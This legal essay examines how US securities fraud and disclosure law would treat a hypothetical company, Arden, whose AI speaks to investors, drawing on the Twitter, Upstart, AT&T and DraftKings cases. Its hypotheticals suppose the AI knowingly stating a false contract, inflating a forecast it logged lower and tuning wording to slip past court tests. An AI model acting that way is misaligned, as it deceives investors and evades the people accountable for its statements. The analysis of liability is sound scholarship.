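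Buying at an inflated price isn't a loss by itself, which is the central point of *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005). Someone who buys at $20.50 and sells at $20.50 the next day has lost nothing. The loss comes when the truth emerges and the price falls. Twitter's shareholders, by contrast, lost money immediately because they sold at a price that the tweet had pushed down.

The investors' expert calculated their loss with an event study, which measures a share's abnormal returns around a piece of news. For later days, he attributed to the tweet a percentage of the gap between Twitter's share price and Musk's $54.20 offer. If the tweet explained a third of the gap, someone who sold when the gap was $15 lost $5 a share.

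He measured no immediate effect on the share price from the 17 May tweet, and declined to give an expert opinion that the tweet had kept the price down. Breyer therefore threw out the verdict on that tweet. If Arden's AI repeated its false claim about the contract on the next call and the share price didn't move, this might not cost the company anything extra.

Musk also objected that the expert had calculated what the share price would have been if he had said nothing, instead of what it would have been if he had told the truth. Breyer saw no difference, because investors already believed, correctly, that the deal was going ahead. At Arden the two prices would differ. Investors would have paid $20 if the AI had said nothing, but they might have paid $20.10 if it had described the talks honestly. That would reduce the damages from 50 cents a share to 40.

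### Who made the statement

Rule 10b-5 makes it unlawful to "make" an untrue statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement, including its content and whether to communicate it. An investment adviser had helped write documents for the mutual funds it managed. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter and held that it had not made the statements in those documents, because the funds were legally separate from it.

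If Arden's AI only drafts the text, it is like a speechwriter, and the executive who approves the text is the maker of the statement. The executive is also the maker if the AI delivers an approved script in a synthetic voice. But when the AI decides what to say, no person appears to have ultimate authority over the statement.

Arden would almost certainly still be the maker of the statement, because the AI speaks in its name on its earnings call. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own answers. Holding any individual liable would be harder. Investors could argue that the directors had ultimate authority because they could switch the system off, but the directors would reply that they never saw the sentence before the AI said it.

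*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of the gap that *Janus* left. Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a brokerage firm, emailed investors a description of a company's assets that he knew was false. His boss had supplied the wording, so under *Janus* Lorenzo wasn't the maker of the statement. The Supreme Court held him liable anyway, because knowingly passing on a lie to investors can be part of a scheme to defraud.

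An investor relations officer at Arden who forwarded the AI's claim knowing that there was no contract would be in Lorenzo's position. An officer who believed the claim would not be, because Lorenzo acted with intent. Tesla's head of investor relations, who assured analysts that there was a firm offer and then said he didn't know what kind, was somewhere in between. The SEC charged only Musk and Tesla.

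Investors can also sue directors for controlling a company that breaks the law. They first have to show that the company broke it, so the case still depends on what Arden intended.

### Whose mind counts

Few people confess to fraud, so courts usually infer scienter from what the defendant did. Breyer found several pieces of evidence against Musk. Musk had a motive to escape or renegotiate the Twitter deal, because Tesla shares were falling and he planned to sell some to pay for the purchase. He already believed that Twitter was full of fake accounts before he signed. He also never told his own team to put the deal on hold.

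An investigation of Arden's AI might produce better evidence of intent than this. For example, its log might read, "No signed contract found. Announcing one would support the share price." If a human chief executive had written that in a diary, it would be strong evidence of intent to mislead investors.

Investors might never see the log. Under a 1995 law, they normally can't demand a company's internal documents until they have stated facts that strongly suggest scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a guilty explanation of those facts must be at least as convincing as any innocent one. Arden has a good innocent explanation, since LLMs sometimes state false things without anyone wanting them to. The board's instruction to support the share price would make the guilty explanation more convincing, but outsiders don't know about that instruction.

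Investors often fill this gap with information from former employees. In May 2026, a case against the charging company ChargePoint survived after earlier attempts had failed, using allegations from nine former employees and a whistleblower's lawsuit. Arden's AI has no colleagues who helped it write the script and could give investors similar information. Guessing at intent is also risky. According to Goodwin, a court in another case ordered a law firm to pay about $287,000 because its complaint alleged scienter without facts to support it.

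Courts also disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's. In 2026, a Texas jury cleared Exxon Mobil and three former executives of misleading investors about oil and gas assets. The judge had told jurors that a company has scienter only if "a single corporate official" has it, and that they couldn't combine what different employees knew. This instruction follows the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, which looks at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a statement or supplied information for it.

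Suppose Arden's sales director knows that there is no contract but misses the call, while the finance chief hears the call but believes the AI. Between them, they know enough to recognise the lie, but under the Exxon instruction Arden has no scienter.

The Seventh Circuit took a more generous view when *Tellabs* returned to it in 2008. Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. An investor wouldn't need to name the guilty official, because somebody senior enough to know the truth must have approved such a dramatic claim. Arden's false contract resembles this example, except that the AI needs no approval. A court might allow the lawsuit to begin on Posner's reasoning, then learn that nobody senior had read the announcement.

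The Sixth Circuit's approach, set out in a 2014 case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, could be more useful to Arden's investors. It also counts the state of mind of senior managers and directors who ignore or tolerate a false statement after the company makes it. If an Arden director heard the call, knew there was no contract and said nothing, that director's knowledge would have given the company the state of mind it lacked when the AI spoke.

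### Three proposals for an AI's intent

Some legal scholars would treat the AI's conduct as the company's. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis argued that an algorithm a company relies on can form part of its mind, much as a notebook can serve as part of a forgetful person's memory. On this view, Arden's log would show what Arden knew and wanted.

US law can already attribute a human executive's fraud to the company. In a 2015 case over the education company ChinaCast, the Ninth Circuit did so even though the chief executive had been looting the company, because shareholders had relied on the authority it gave him. Arden's board has given its AI the same kind of authority.

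It is hard to decide what an AI knows. In Liu and Liu's experiments, models could report a risk correctly when asked about it, but ignored it when judging the company. Arden's AI announced on the call that the chain had signed, but it might likewise have answered "no" if someone had then asked whether the chain had signed. A court would need some way to choose between those two statements. In a 2020 dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court avoided the question by looking at what the programmer knew. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at Arden had written a rule for what the AI should say about hardware stores.

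Treating the AI's state of mind as the company's could also punish the wrong people. Arden's current shareholders would pay the damages, including some who bought at the inflated price, while the directors who gave the instruction might pay nothing.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued for holding the people and companies that use AI to objective standards, rather than trying to determine what the AI intended. One standard is reasonable care, and another is to presume that a system intends the foreseeable results of its actions. A court could then compare the AI's announcement with what a careful company would have said, without deciding whether the AI had lied or made a mistake.

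Judges couldn't easily adopt a negligence standard for Rule 10b-5. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence isn't enough under the law behind the rule, because that law prohibits "manipulative or deceptive" conduct. Congress would probably have to change the law, and it might hesitate. One tweet about Twitter could cost $2.5 billion, and a negligence standard would expose companies to claims of that size for honest mistakes. Careful companies might respond by telling investors less.

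Under a third proposal, courts would find scienter in a reckless decision to use the AI. Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) proposes a sliding scale, in which courts would keep the ordinary tests of intent where people supervise an AI or can see how it works, and relax them where it acts alone or is opaque. At Arden, the inquiry would shift to the board, which gave a system a goal that could encourage misleading investors and let it communicate with them without review.

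This seems the easiest of the three to reconcile with existing law, because most courts already accept extreme recklessness as scienter. If directors had seen their own system deceive people as often as Grok 4.5 did in Xu and colleagues' tests, and still told it to support the share price, they would struggle to claim that the false contract surprised them.

But courts normally ask whether the defendant was reckless about the particular statement, and a general risk may not be enough. Suppose Arden's AI makes 2,000 factual statements to investors in a quarter, and each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of being false. The chance of at least one false statement is:

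1 − (1,999 ÷ 2,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The board knows that the AI will probably say something false this quarter, even though each statement is 99.95% likely to be true. A human executive who was 99.95% sure of a statement wouldn't be reckless in making it. Whether the directors were reckless depends on whether a court considers the risk that a particular statement is false or the risk that the system makes any false statement during the quarter.

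The proposal could also discourage boards from testing their AI, because a bad result might become evidence against them. Courts could respond by treating a refusal to test as reckless in itself, but they would then have to decide how much testing is enough, with little established practice for comparison.

### The negligence route

The SEC can avoid having to prove intent by bringing cases under certain parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Section 17(a)(1), which covers schemes to defraud. The SEC need only prove negligence under Section 17(a)(2), which covers obtaining money through untrue statements, and Section 17(a)(3), which covers deceiving buyers. It used both of these provisions against Interface and Rollins.

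The SEC could therefore ask whether Arden had taken reasonable care, without addressing the AI's state of mind. Arden would find it hard to explain why it hadn't used an inexpensive program to check every announced contract against a list of signed ones.

The biggest limit is the phrase "offer or sale". If Arden sold 5 million new shares the day after the call, buyers would overpay by 50 cents per share, and the company would obtain $2.5 million through the false contract. If it sold none, the SEC would have to find another offer or sale, such as shares issued to employees. Supporting the price of shares that investors trade among themselves doesn't directly bring Arden any money.

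Investors generally can't sue under Section 17(a), and the penalties for negligence are lower than for fraud. Even the fraud and controls charges over Tesla produced only $40 million for harmed investors. A careful company could also escape liability entirely. If Arden had tested its AI thoroughly and required approval for new contracts, and the AI had announced one anyway, the SEC might be unable to show that anyone was negligent.

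### Lying to sell shares

Section 9(a)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act seems to fit this case closely. It bans false or misleading statements of material fact made to induce others to buy or sell a security. It applies if the speaker knew the statement was false or "had reasonable ground to believe" so, which seems easier to prove than intent to deceive. The board's instruction to support the share price would help show that purpose, and Arden's empty contract file would supply the reasonable ground.

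But unlike most of Section 17(a), it requires a purpose, so a court would have to decide whether the AI's purpose or the board's counts. It applies only to brokers, dealers and people who are buying or selling the security, or offering to. Investors can use it to sue only someone who took part wilfully, and they must show that the statement affected the price they paid. If Arden sold no shares, someone who bought from another investor at $20.50 could sue only under Rule 10b-5, and would have to prove scienter.

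## The Upstart lawsuit: optimism, omissions and forecasts

If Arden's AI gives only its one-sided explanation, investors will have no false contract to cite. The explanation's figures are all correct, and it leaves out only that higher prices may be driving customers away. Anyone who overpays for the shares would have to show that selective optimism can break the law. Shareholders of Upstart, a US company that uses AI to assess applicants for personal loans, have been making a similar argument in court since 2022.

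### "A fairly magical thing"

Upstart sold its first public shares for $20 each in December 2020. It told investors that its model judged borrowers better than traditional methods did, and would handle a recession "far better than a traditional system would". The share price passed $400 in October 2021.

Then interest rates rose and more borrowers defaulted. In May 2022 Upstart reported $604 million of loans and related assets on its own books, up from $261 million a quarter earlier. It had previously said it would keep only a limited amount of loans for research. It also cut its revenue forecast for the year by $150 million, and the shares fell 56% in a day. By November, losses on its loans were 25% higher than the model had predicted, and the shares had fallen to $17.06. This account comes from *In re Upstart Holdings, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024), a related complaint in which two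 shareholders sue Upstart's directors on the company's behalf.

In September 2023 Algenon Marbley, a federal judge in southern Ohio, decided which of the investors' claims could go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so he didn't decide whether Upstart had misled anyone.

The judge dismissed the claim over Upstart's description of its model as a "fairly magical thing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*. But he let investors sue over statements that the model had a "significant advantage" over "traditional FICO-based models" (FICO is a widely used US credit score) and could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy. *Judge* (2023), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported that he also dismissed the claim over a promise that the model would "shine" in risky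 periods, but allowed the claim over Upstart's statement that the model could approve more loans at lower rates.

The statements that failed to support the lawsuit were puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The Ninth Circuit (2023) distinguishes fact from puffery by whether a statement can be proved true or false. Under that test, describing a product as magic is puffery, while a claim about default rates under two scoring methods is factual because it can be checked against loan records.

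Some rulings are less clear-cut. A California court dismissed a case over Tesla's self-driving technology in 2024 and, the Daily Journal reports, treated "superhuman" as vague corporate optimism. A Michigan court held that investors couldn't sue over a claim that cars from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, were "safer than a human driver", according to Alston & Bird (2025), though accident rates seem at least as measurable as loan losses. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes the Cruise ruling as stricter about technical AI terms than about plain English, which gives companies a reason to boast in everyday words.

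The Upstart case is still a long way from a verdict. Marbley's court allowed the investors to sue as a class in March 2025, and six months later it let them restore claims against Third Point, an investment firm with links to a former Upstart director. Third Point has asked the court to dismiss those claims. As of August 2026, the court had not set a hearing date, according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). Upstart says the remaining claims have no merit.

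Another investor sued in April 2026 over a newer version, Model 22. The investor alleges that the model overreacted to bad economic news and turned away too many borrowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). Investors in the Ohio case say the earlier model reacted too little.

### Purchases made by hand

Albert Saniger also marketed his shopping app, Nate, as working "like magic" (quoted in Leiva, 2025). He told investors that it used AI to complete purchases on shopping websites. The SEC sued him for fraud in April 2025, and federal prosecutors brought a parallel case.

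In February 2020 an investor's employee asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming Nate's users were representative of the whole world, and more than 99% of the time for its target customers. But according to the complaint (SEC, 2025), contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

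The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure investors' test purchases went through. It says he gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so they could quickly process any later orders by hand. The purchases were real, so these demonstrations could mislead an investor even if nobody said anything false.

Nate raised over $42 million, and Saniger sold about $3 million of his own shares. If the allegations are true, this is a much easier case than Upstart's, because Nate had almost no automation and the conditions Saniger attached to his percentages couldn't make them true. Upstart had a working model, and the dispute is over how well it worked.

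Exaggerated claims about AI have become a regular source of lawsuits. AI-related securities class actions rose sharply in 2024, stayed high in 2025 and were on pace to match that level in 2026, according to Charles River Associates (2026), though some of these cases also include complaints unrelated to AI. AI-related cases have also become a larger share of all securities class actions. Investors filed 207 federal cases in total in 2025, fewer than in 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes the second Upstart suit as the latest against a company that applied AI to a traditional business and then disappointed investors.

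On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. His main concern was whether "people are making accurate disclosures about material information", and where they weren't, he said, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Woodcock was discussing what companies say about AI and didn't address companies that let an AI speak for them, which would be the issue at Arden.

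### Opinions

Arden's AI might put "we believe" in front of its explanation. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered the pharmacy company Omnicare's statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government had sued over some of the payments Omnicare received from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong.

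As Breyer noted in the Twitter case, this doesn't protect an insincere opinion or one that implies false facts. For example, a company that says "We believe our new drill sells well because it has the longest battery life on the market" isn't protected if a rival's battery lasts longer.

An opinion can also mislead by omission if investors would assume the speaker has a better basis for it than they do. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But the company needn't mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved, because investors know that people weigh conflicting evidence when forming opinions. *Omnicare* was about documents for a sale of new shares, but lower courts have widely applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

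### Silence and half-truths

The original Upstart complaint mostly listed things the company hadn't disclosed. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, these included the model's inability to account adequately for interest rates. Since 2024, investors have had to tie omissions like this to a statement the company made.

That requirement comes from *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*. Macquarie owned tanks for storing heavy fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to restrict the fuel's use. SEC rules require companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their business. Investors said Macquarie wrongly failed to discuss the shipping rule. When Macquarie reported a fall in storage contracts, its shares dropped 41%.

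The Supreme Court unanimously held that a half-truth can support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, but a pure omission, where the company says nothing on a subject, can't. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

Upstart's investors can meet this requirement quite easily. If the model responded badly to rising rates, that bears directly on the claim that it could "respond very dynamically".

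The SEC can still act against a company that omits a trend it was required to disclose in its reports. If Arden sold new shares under a registration statement that left out legally required facts, investors could also sue under a different law from the one behind Rule 10b-5.

### The safe harbour, phrase by phrase

Forecasts get extra protection from the safe harbour that Congress created in 1995. It covers "forward-looking statements", such as earnings forecasts, plans for future operations, and the assumptions behind either. It covers a forecast like "Unit sales will recover by spring", but not "Builders are paying more for better tools", which is a claim about the present.

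Congress did not extend the legal protection for forecasts to those made in an initial public offering or in financial statements that follow accounting rules. Arden's warranty reserve is in effect a forecast of how many drills will break, but it is unprotected because it appears in the company's financial statements.

The safe harbour applies only to lawsuits by investors ("private actions"), so the SEC can still challenge a forecast. In August 2026 the SEC settled with an AI start-up over alleged misrepresentations, including some about projected revenue, according to its *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026).

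A company can protect a forecast by identifying it as one and adding "meaningful cautionary statements", which must name important factors that could make the forecast wrong. "Actual results may differ" isn't enough by itself, but "builders may switch to cheaper rivals" might be. Courts often reject a warning that something might happen if it already has. On an earnings call, the speaker can refer listeners to a written list of risks, which is why these calls usually open with a safe-harbour statement. In the Tesla case, the court treated projected launch dates as forecasts and accepted some of the company's warnings.

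The conditions for protection are joined by "or", so a company that gave no useful warning is still protected unless the investor proves "actual knowledge" that the forecast was false or misleading. Recklessness, which can support other fraud claims, isn't enough. Most appeals courts that have considered the question also read "or" to mean that a good enough warning protects even a forecast the speaker knew was false.

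Marbley found that the facts alleged against Upstart pointed to actual knowledge. He cited the executives' "suspiciously timed insider sales" and their disregard for the latest facts. Three co-founders sold more than $470 million of shares between August 2021 and March 2022, according to a related shareholder complaint.

The law also specifies whose knowledge counts. If a "natural person" makes the forecast, the investor must prove that this person knew it was false or misleading. If a company makes it, the investor must prove that an "executive officer" made or approved it knowing it was false or misleading.

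### If only the AI knew

Suppose Arden's AI tells analysts on the call that the company expects to earn 51 cents a share next quarter. The AI's log contains an estimate of 46 cents and a note that the higher figure would support the share price. No one else at Arden has seen either number, and the AI gives no warnings.

A human chief executive who had written the same note would probably lose the safe harbour, but Arden might keep it because the AI isn't a natural person and probably isn't an executive officer either. The SEC's general definition of an executive officer covers some people who make policy without an officer's title, but US securities law defines a "person" as a human being, a company or a government body. Unless an officer approved the forecast knowing it was false, the investors' claim would fail even if they had the log.

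The proposals for dealing with an AI's intent don't easily solve this. A court might accept Diamantis's argument that the AI is part of Arden's mind, but the safe harbour depends on what an executive officer knew, not on what the company knew. Showing that the board was reckless to use the system wouldn't help either, because the investors must prove actual knowledge. If a director knew the truth and let the forecast stand, that knowledge might not count, since directors aren't necessarily executive officers.

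The result would change if the finance chief had seen the 46-cent estimate and still approved the 51-cent forecast. It might also change if an officer had set up the system to hide its estimates from management, because courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. An officer who never looked would be much safer, so the safe harbour gives Arden's officers a reason not to read their own AI's forecasts.

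Congress could fix this by treating any system that a company authorises to issue forecasts as an executive officer for this purpose. Courts would still have to decide what counts as the system's knowledge, but it would be a fairly easy case if the system logged 46 cents and then gave 51 cents on the call.

### When Arden's explanation becomes a half-truth

The one-sided explanation is about why builders behaved as they did last quarter, so the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't protect it. It isn't puffery either, because Arden could check it by asking customers. The best defence is that it's an opinion about published figures.

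If Arden has no other evidence about its customers, the explanation is probably lawful. The press release shows that prices rose 5% and unit sales fell 3%, so any analyst can work out that the higher prices may be the problem. *Omnicare* doesn't require the AI to present the case against its own explanation. A complaint from one sales representative wouldn't change this, just as one junior lawyer's doubts wouldn't.

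Now suppose Arden has surveyed 200 customers who stopped buying its tools, and 130 of them blamed the price. Investors can't learn this from the press release. They would expect an executive who explains the sales figures to have considered the company's own survey, and 65% is far more than a few isolated complaints. Omitting the survey would probably make the explanation a half-truth. The AI could avoid this by mentioning the survey and explaining why it still expects builders to pay more.

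Small changes in wording can matter too. If the AI says "our research shows that builders will pay more" and there is no such research, it has made a false statement of fact. If an analyst asks whether higher prices are driving customers away, the AI can generally decline to answer. But if it says it has seen no sign of this while the survey is in its files, it is in much the same position as Saniger was when an investor asked how often humans had to get involved.

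In the hardest case, there is no survey, and the AI lists ten explanations that fit the sales figures, estimates how each would affect the share price, and presents the one that would raise it most. Its log records a 30% chance that this explanation is right. If the AI then says "we believe", the statement looks insincere, though a court would first have to decide whether Arden can hold a belief through its software.

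Investors could also argue that the AI misled them about the basis for its opinion. Investors who hear a company explain its sales assume it chose the explanation at least partly because the evidence supported it. If the AI chose the explanation only for its effect on the share price, that assumption is wrong. This argument seems a reasonable extension of *Omnicare*. Arden would reply that investors already know companies favour flattering explanations, and that any explanation that fits the figures has some basis. Investors would still need to prove scienter and the other elements of fraud.

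### How much optimism to allow

There are good reasons not to hold executives liable for every mistaken explanation. Explanations that an honest executive thinks are 70% likely to be right will still be wrong three times in ten. If each mistake led to an expensive lawsuit, the executive might stop explaining results at all. Jurors would also already know which explanation was right, which can make an honest mistake look like a lie.

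Requiring companies to list every explanation that fits wouldn't work well either. Many explanations can fit the same few figures, and a long list could hide the one that matters. In Liu and Liu's experiments, unrelated text was enough to weaken a model's response to a serious risk.

But the puffery rule assumes that reasonable investors ignore vague praise, and Huang and colleagues' study of press releases suggests that many don't. Barron and Fries also found that investors don't fully discount biased explanations.

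An AI could also use the court rulings as a drafting guide. It could replace a testable phrase like "significant advantage" with "fairly magical", attach a specific warning to every forecast, and keep searching for the most persuasive version a court would allow. Lawyers already help executives do some of this, but they can't test thousands of versions before a call. Akbulut and colleagues' trial suggested that a ban on false statements may do little to limit an AI's influence anyway.

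I would keep the latitude for explanations that a company chose because of the evidence, but remove it where the company's records show that its AI chose an explanation because of how it would affect the share price. An honest executive could still be wrong without facing a lawsuit, and nobody would have to list ten explanations. Companies would have to keep those records, because otherwise Arden could escape liability by deleting the log.

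## AT&T's private calls to analysts: selective disclosure and sign-off

A one-sided explanation is harder to challenge when Arden's AI gives it to a single fund in private. US law limits what a company may reveal that way, and the SEC won a record penalty under that law over AT&T's phone calls to analysts in 2016.

### Twenty firms in seven weeks

AT&T had missed the consensus revenue forecast in each of the previous two quarters, the second time by $600 million. Customers were keeping their phones longer, so AT&T sold fewer new ones than analysts expected. The trial judge's opinion, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (Engelmayer, 2022), quotes a January 2016 email in which Michael Viola, the head of investor relations, told a colleague they would have to "nip 1Q in the bud".

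AT&T could have warned everyone at once, as it had the previous autumn when it told the Wall Street Journal that revenue forecasts were too high. This time executives considered an official filing about weak phone sales but decided against it. On 9 March the finance chief told an investor conference that he "wouldn't be surprised" if the slowdown in phone upgrades continued, but he gave no figure for the current quarter.

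Three investor relations staff started calling analysts the same day, and over almost seven weeks they reached about 20 firms. On 15 March one of them, Christopher Womack, emailed Viola that revenue from phones and other equipment was on track to fall about 20%. The next day Womack spoke to an analyst at UBS, who typed "down 20%" into her spreadsheet. Within two days UBS changed its forecast for that revenue from 8.1% growth to an 18.2% fall.

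Michael Black's calls were more subtle. On 22 March he drew up a chart showing that ten leading analysts expected equipment revenue to fall by 1.6% on average, while AT&T expected a fall of 11.5%. Two analysts who spoke to him that day wrote down a "consensus" fall of between 15% and 21%. Black may have been passing off internal estimates as other people's forecasts. Or he may have been quoting only the analysts who had recently changed their forecasts, as he told another analyst in April. But several of those analysts had done so after a call from AT&T.

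Analysts' consensus forecast fell from $41.311 billion on 1 March to $40.468 billion on 25 April. The next day AT&T reported $40.535 billion, beating the forecast by $67 million, or less than 0.2%. According to the SEC, forecasts had started more than 0.5% too high in 25 quarters since 2006, and this was the only one of them in which analysts ended up below the actual result.

The defendants denied giving analysts any secret figures. Several analysts testified that the figures wouldn't have mattered because AT&T made little or no profit on phones. One said "nobody is buying or selling the stock based on the upgrade rate". The third caller, Kent Evans, said he made one of his calls to make sure the analyst had heard the finance chief's public remarks. He admitted this alone wouldn't have taken the call's full 14 minutes.

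In September 2022 Engelmayer refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. He called the evidence that the information was material and nonpublic "formidable", but thought a jury could find for either side on whether the three men knew this or were reckless about it. SEC (2022) announced in December that AT&T would pay $6.25 million to settle and the three men would pay $25,000 each. AT&T's penalty equalled about 20 minutes of its revenue in the quarter at issue. Neither the company nor the men admitted wrongdoing.

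### Regulation FD

The rule in this case is Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 to address a gap in insider-trading law. Since *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a person who leaks company information has generally been liable only if they personally gain from it, and an executive who helps a favourite analyst may gain nothing.

Regulation FD requires a company to disclose material nonpublic information to the public if it gives that information to investment professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company can still confide in its lawyers and bankers, or in anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret. The rule doesn't cover disclosure to a private investor who is only thinking of buying Arden's shares, which is an odd omission if an AI is answering anyone who writes in.

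If the disclosure is intentional, the company must tell the public at the same moment. A disclosure counts as intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. After an unintentional disclosure, the company must publish the information promptly, which means within 24 hours of a senior official learning about the disclosure or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

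Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so someone who bought AT&T shares during those seven weeks without the analysts' information couldn't sue under it. Failing to publish the information also isn't by itself a breach of Rule 10b-5. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), the court noted that the SEC has used its power sparingly and has signalled that it won't pursue "close calls".

The SEC did act over two social media posts. On 27 July 2023, a week before DraftKings published its results, the sports betting company's public relations firm posted on the chief executive's personal X account that DraftKings was seeing "really strong growth" in states where it already operated. The firm posted something similar on LinkedIn (Mondo Visione's *SEC Charges DraftKings With Selectively Disclosing Nonpublic Information* (2024)). It soon took the posts down at DraftKings's request, but DraftKings didn't publish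 the information properly until it released its results. DraftKings paid a $200,000 penalty. The SEC treated the disclosure as unintentional and penalised the delay, according to Covington's *Nonpublic Information Disclosed on CEO's Social Media Accounts* (2024).

Even if anyone can read its posts, a company can use social media for such news only if it has told investors which accounts to watch and what to expect there, as O'Melveny explains.

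The SEC considered "really strong growth" material, although a judge in an investors' lawsuit might well dismiss the same words as puffery. DraftKings settled, so no court ruled on the question. DraftKings staff reviewed and approved the firm's content before it went out, according to BCLP's *Social Media Posts Result in SEC Fines for Regulation FD Violations* (2024), but this did not prevent the mistake. A reviewer checking only whether the statement was true would have missed the problem.

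### When the speaker is an AI

Suppose Arden's AI discloses the 49.4 cents figure to a fund a week early. Regulation FD applies to a company "or any person acting on its behalf", which includes agents who regularly talk to investors. Software probably isn't a "person" here, just as it probably isn't an executive officer under the safe harbour for forecasts. That shouldn't help Arden much, because the rule also covers disclosures by the company itself. A message from a system that Arden has authorised to answer its investors is Arden's own, just as DraftKings was responsible for a post that an outside firm had written.

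It is harder to say whether the disclosure was intentional. If the AI's knowledge counts as Arden's, Arden broke the rule as soon as the message went out. If only human knowledge counts, and nobody at Arden saw the message, the disclosure was unintentional and Arden doesn't have to publish the figure until a senior official learns of the leak. Officials who never read the AI's messages may never learn of it, so Arden may never have to publish the figure.

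The SEC could answer that Arden was reckless to let a system with access to unpublished results write to investors without a filter. It could also fault Arden's disclosure controls, as it did Tesla's. Both arguments seem reasonable, but a company that reads its AI's messages would still face a deadline that a less careful company could avoid.

### Different facts for different funds

In the basic version of private tailoring, the AI tells the pension fund and the growth fund different facts, all of which are already in Arden's filings. The AI has disclosed nothing new, so Regulation FD doesn't apply.

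In 2005 a court dismissed the SEC's case against the software company Siebel Systems, whose finance chief had spoken optimistically about business at private meetings with investors. The judge found that the remarks added nothing material to what was already public, and that executives speaking in private needn't repeat public statements word for word.

The SEC did better in 2010 against the retailer Office Depot, which had realised that it would probably miss analysts' forecasts. Office Depot's staff called analysts and, without mentioning the shortfall, reminded them of the company's earlier public warnings and of what similar companies had said about the slowing economy. Analysts then lowered their forecasts. Office Depot paid $1 million, and its chief executive and finance chief paid $50,000 each. Because the case was settled, it carries less legal weight than the Siebel ruling.

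The two cases are compatible if the company's reason for choosing those facts is what matters. Office Depot's staff chose theirs to convey something that only insiders knew. AT&T had trained its staff on this risk with a law firm's memo, which warned that the SEC would consider tone, emphasis and "winks and nods" as well as words.

An AI could wink by accident. Suppose Arden's system can see unpublished results, and it mentions rival toolmakers in 40% of its answers when a quarter is going well and in 60% when it is going badly. One answer reveals very little. But if a fund asks 20 questions and rivals come up in 12 of the answers, that pattern is more likely in a bad quarter by a factor of:

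(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹² × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁸ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5

A fund that started with even odds would now put the chance of a bad quarter at about 84%, although it received only public information. When the SEC adopted Regulation FD, it said that a company may give an analyst an immaterial detail that happens to complete the analyst's understanding, but may not split material news into immaterial pieces. Neither description quite fits a pattern that nobody planned. Arden could avoid the problem by keeping unpublished figures away from the part of the system that answers investors.

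Rule 10b-5 still applies to private messages, so it is risky for the AI to contradict itself in them. Arden pays out its whole profit of about $200 million a year, so it would have to borrow to fund a new range of drills. If the AI tells the pension fund that the dividend has first claim on the money, and tells the growth fund that the drills do, one of them has received a false statement. That fund would still have to prove reliance and loss, but it would at least have the message in writing.

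If the two accounts are true and consistent, and neither is a half-truth, the AI has probably broken no US securities law. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that its advantage over human persuaders would be biggest in private written replies.

Arden could give up some of that advantage by publishing all the AI's answers on its website, without the investors' names. The pension fund could then read what the growth fund heard, and analysts could use their own software to look for contradictions. But some funds would stop asking questions that reveal what they plan to buy, so investors might learn less from the conversations. A law requiring publication would have the same drawback, though funds could still ask questions anonymously.

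### What the chief executive has to sign

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to each certify every annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. Section 906 requires a second certificate, and an executive who wilfully signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the section's requirements can go to prison for up to 20 years.

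Neither executive can use a power of attorney to have someone else sign. A company that gave an AI the title of chief executive would still need a person to sign.

The words "to their knowledge" give a signer some protection. If Arden's AI cuts the warranty estimate and the finance chief doesn't know why, the certificate may be an honest mistake. But the two executives also certify that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls and have evaluated whether those controls work. A finance chief who had never checked how the AI set its estimates would find it hard to certify that honestly.

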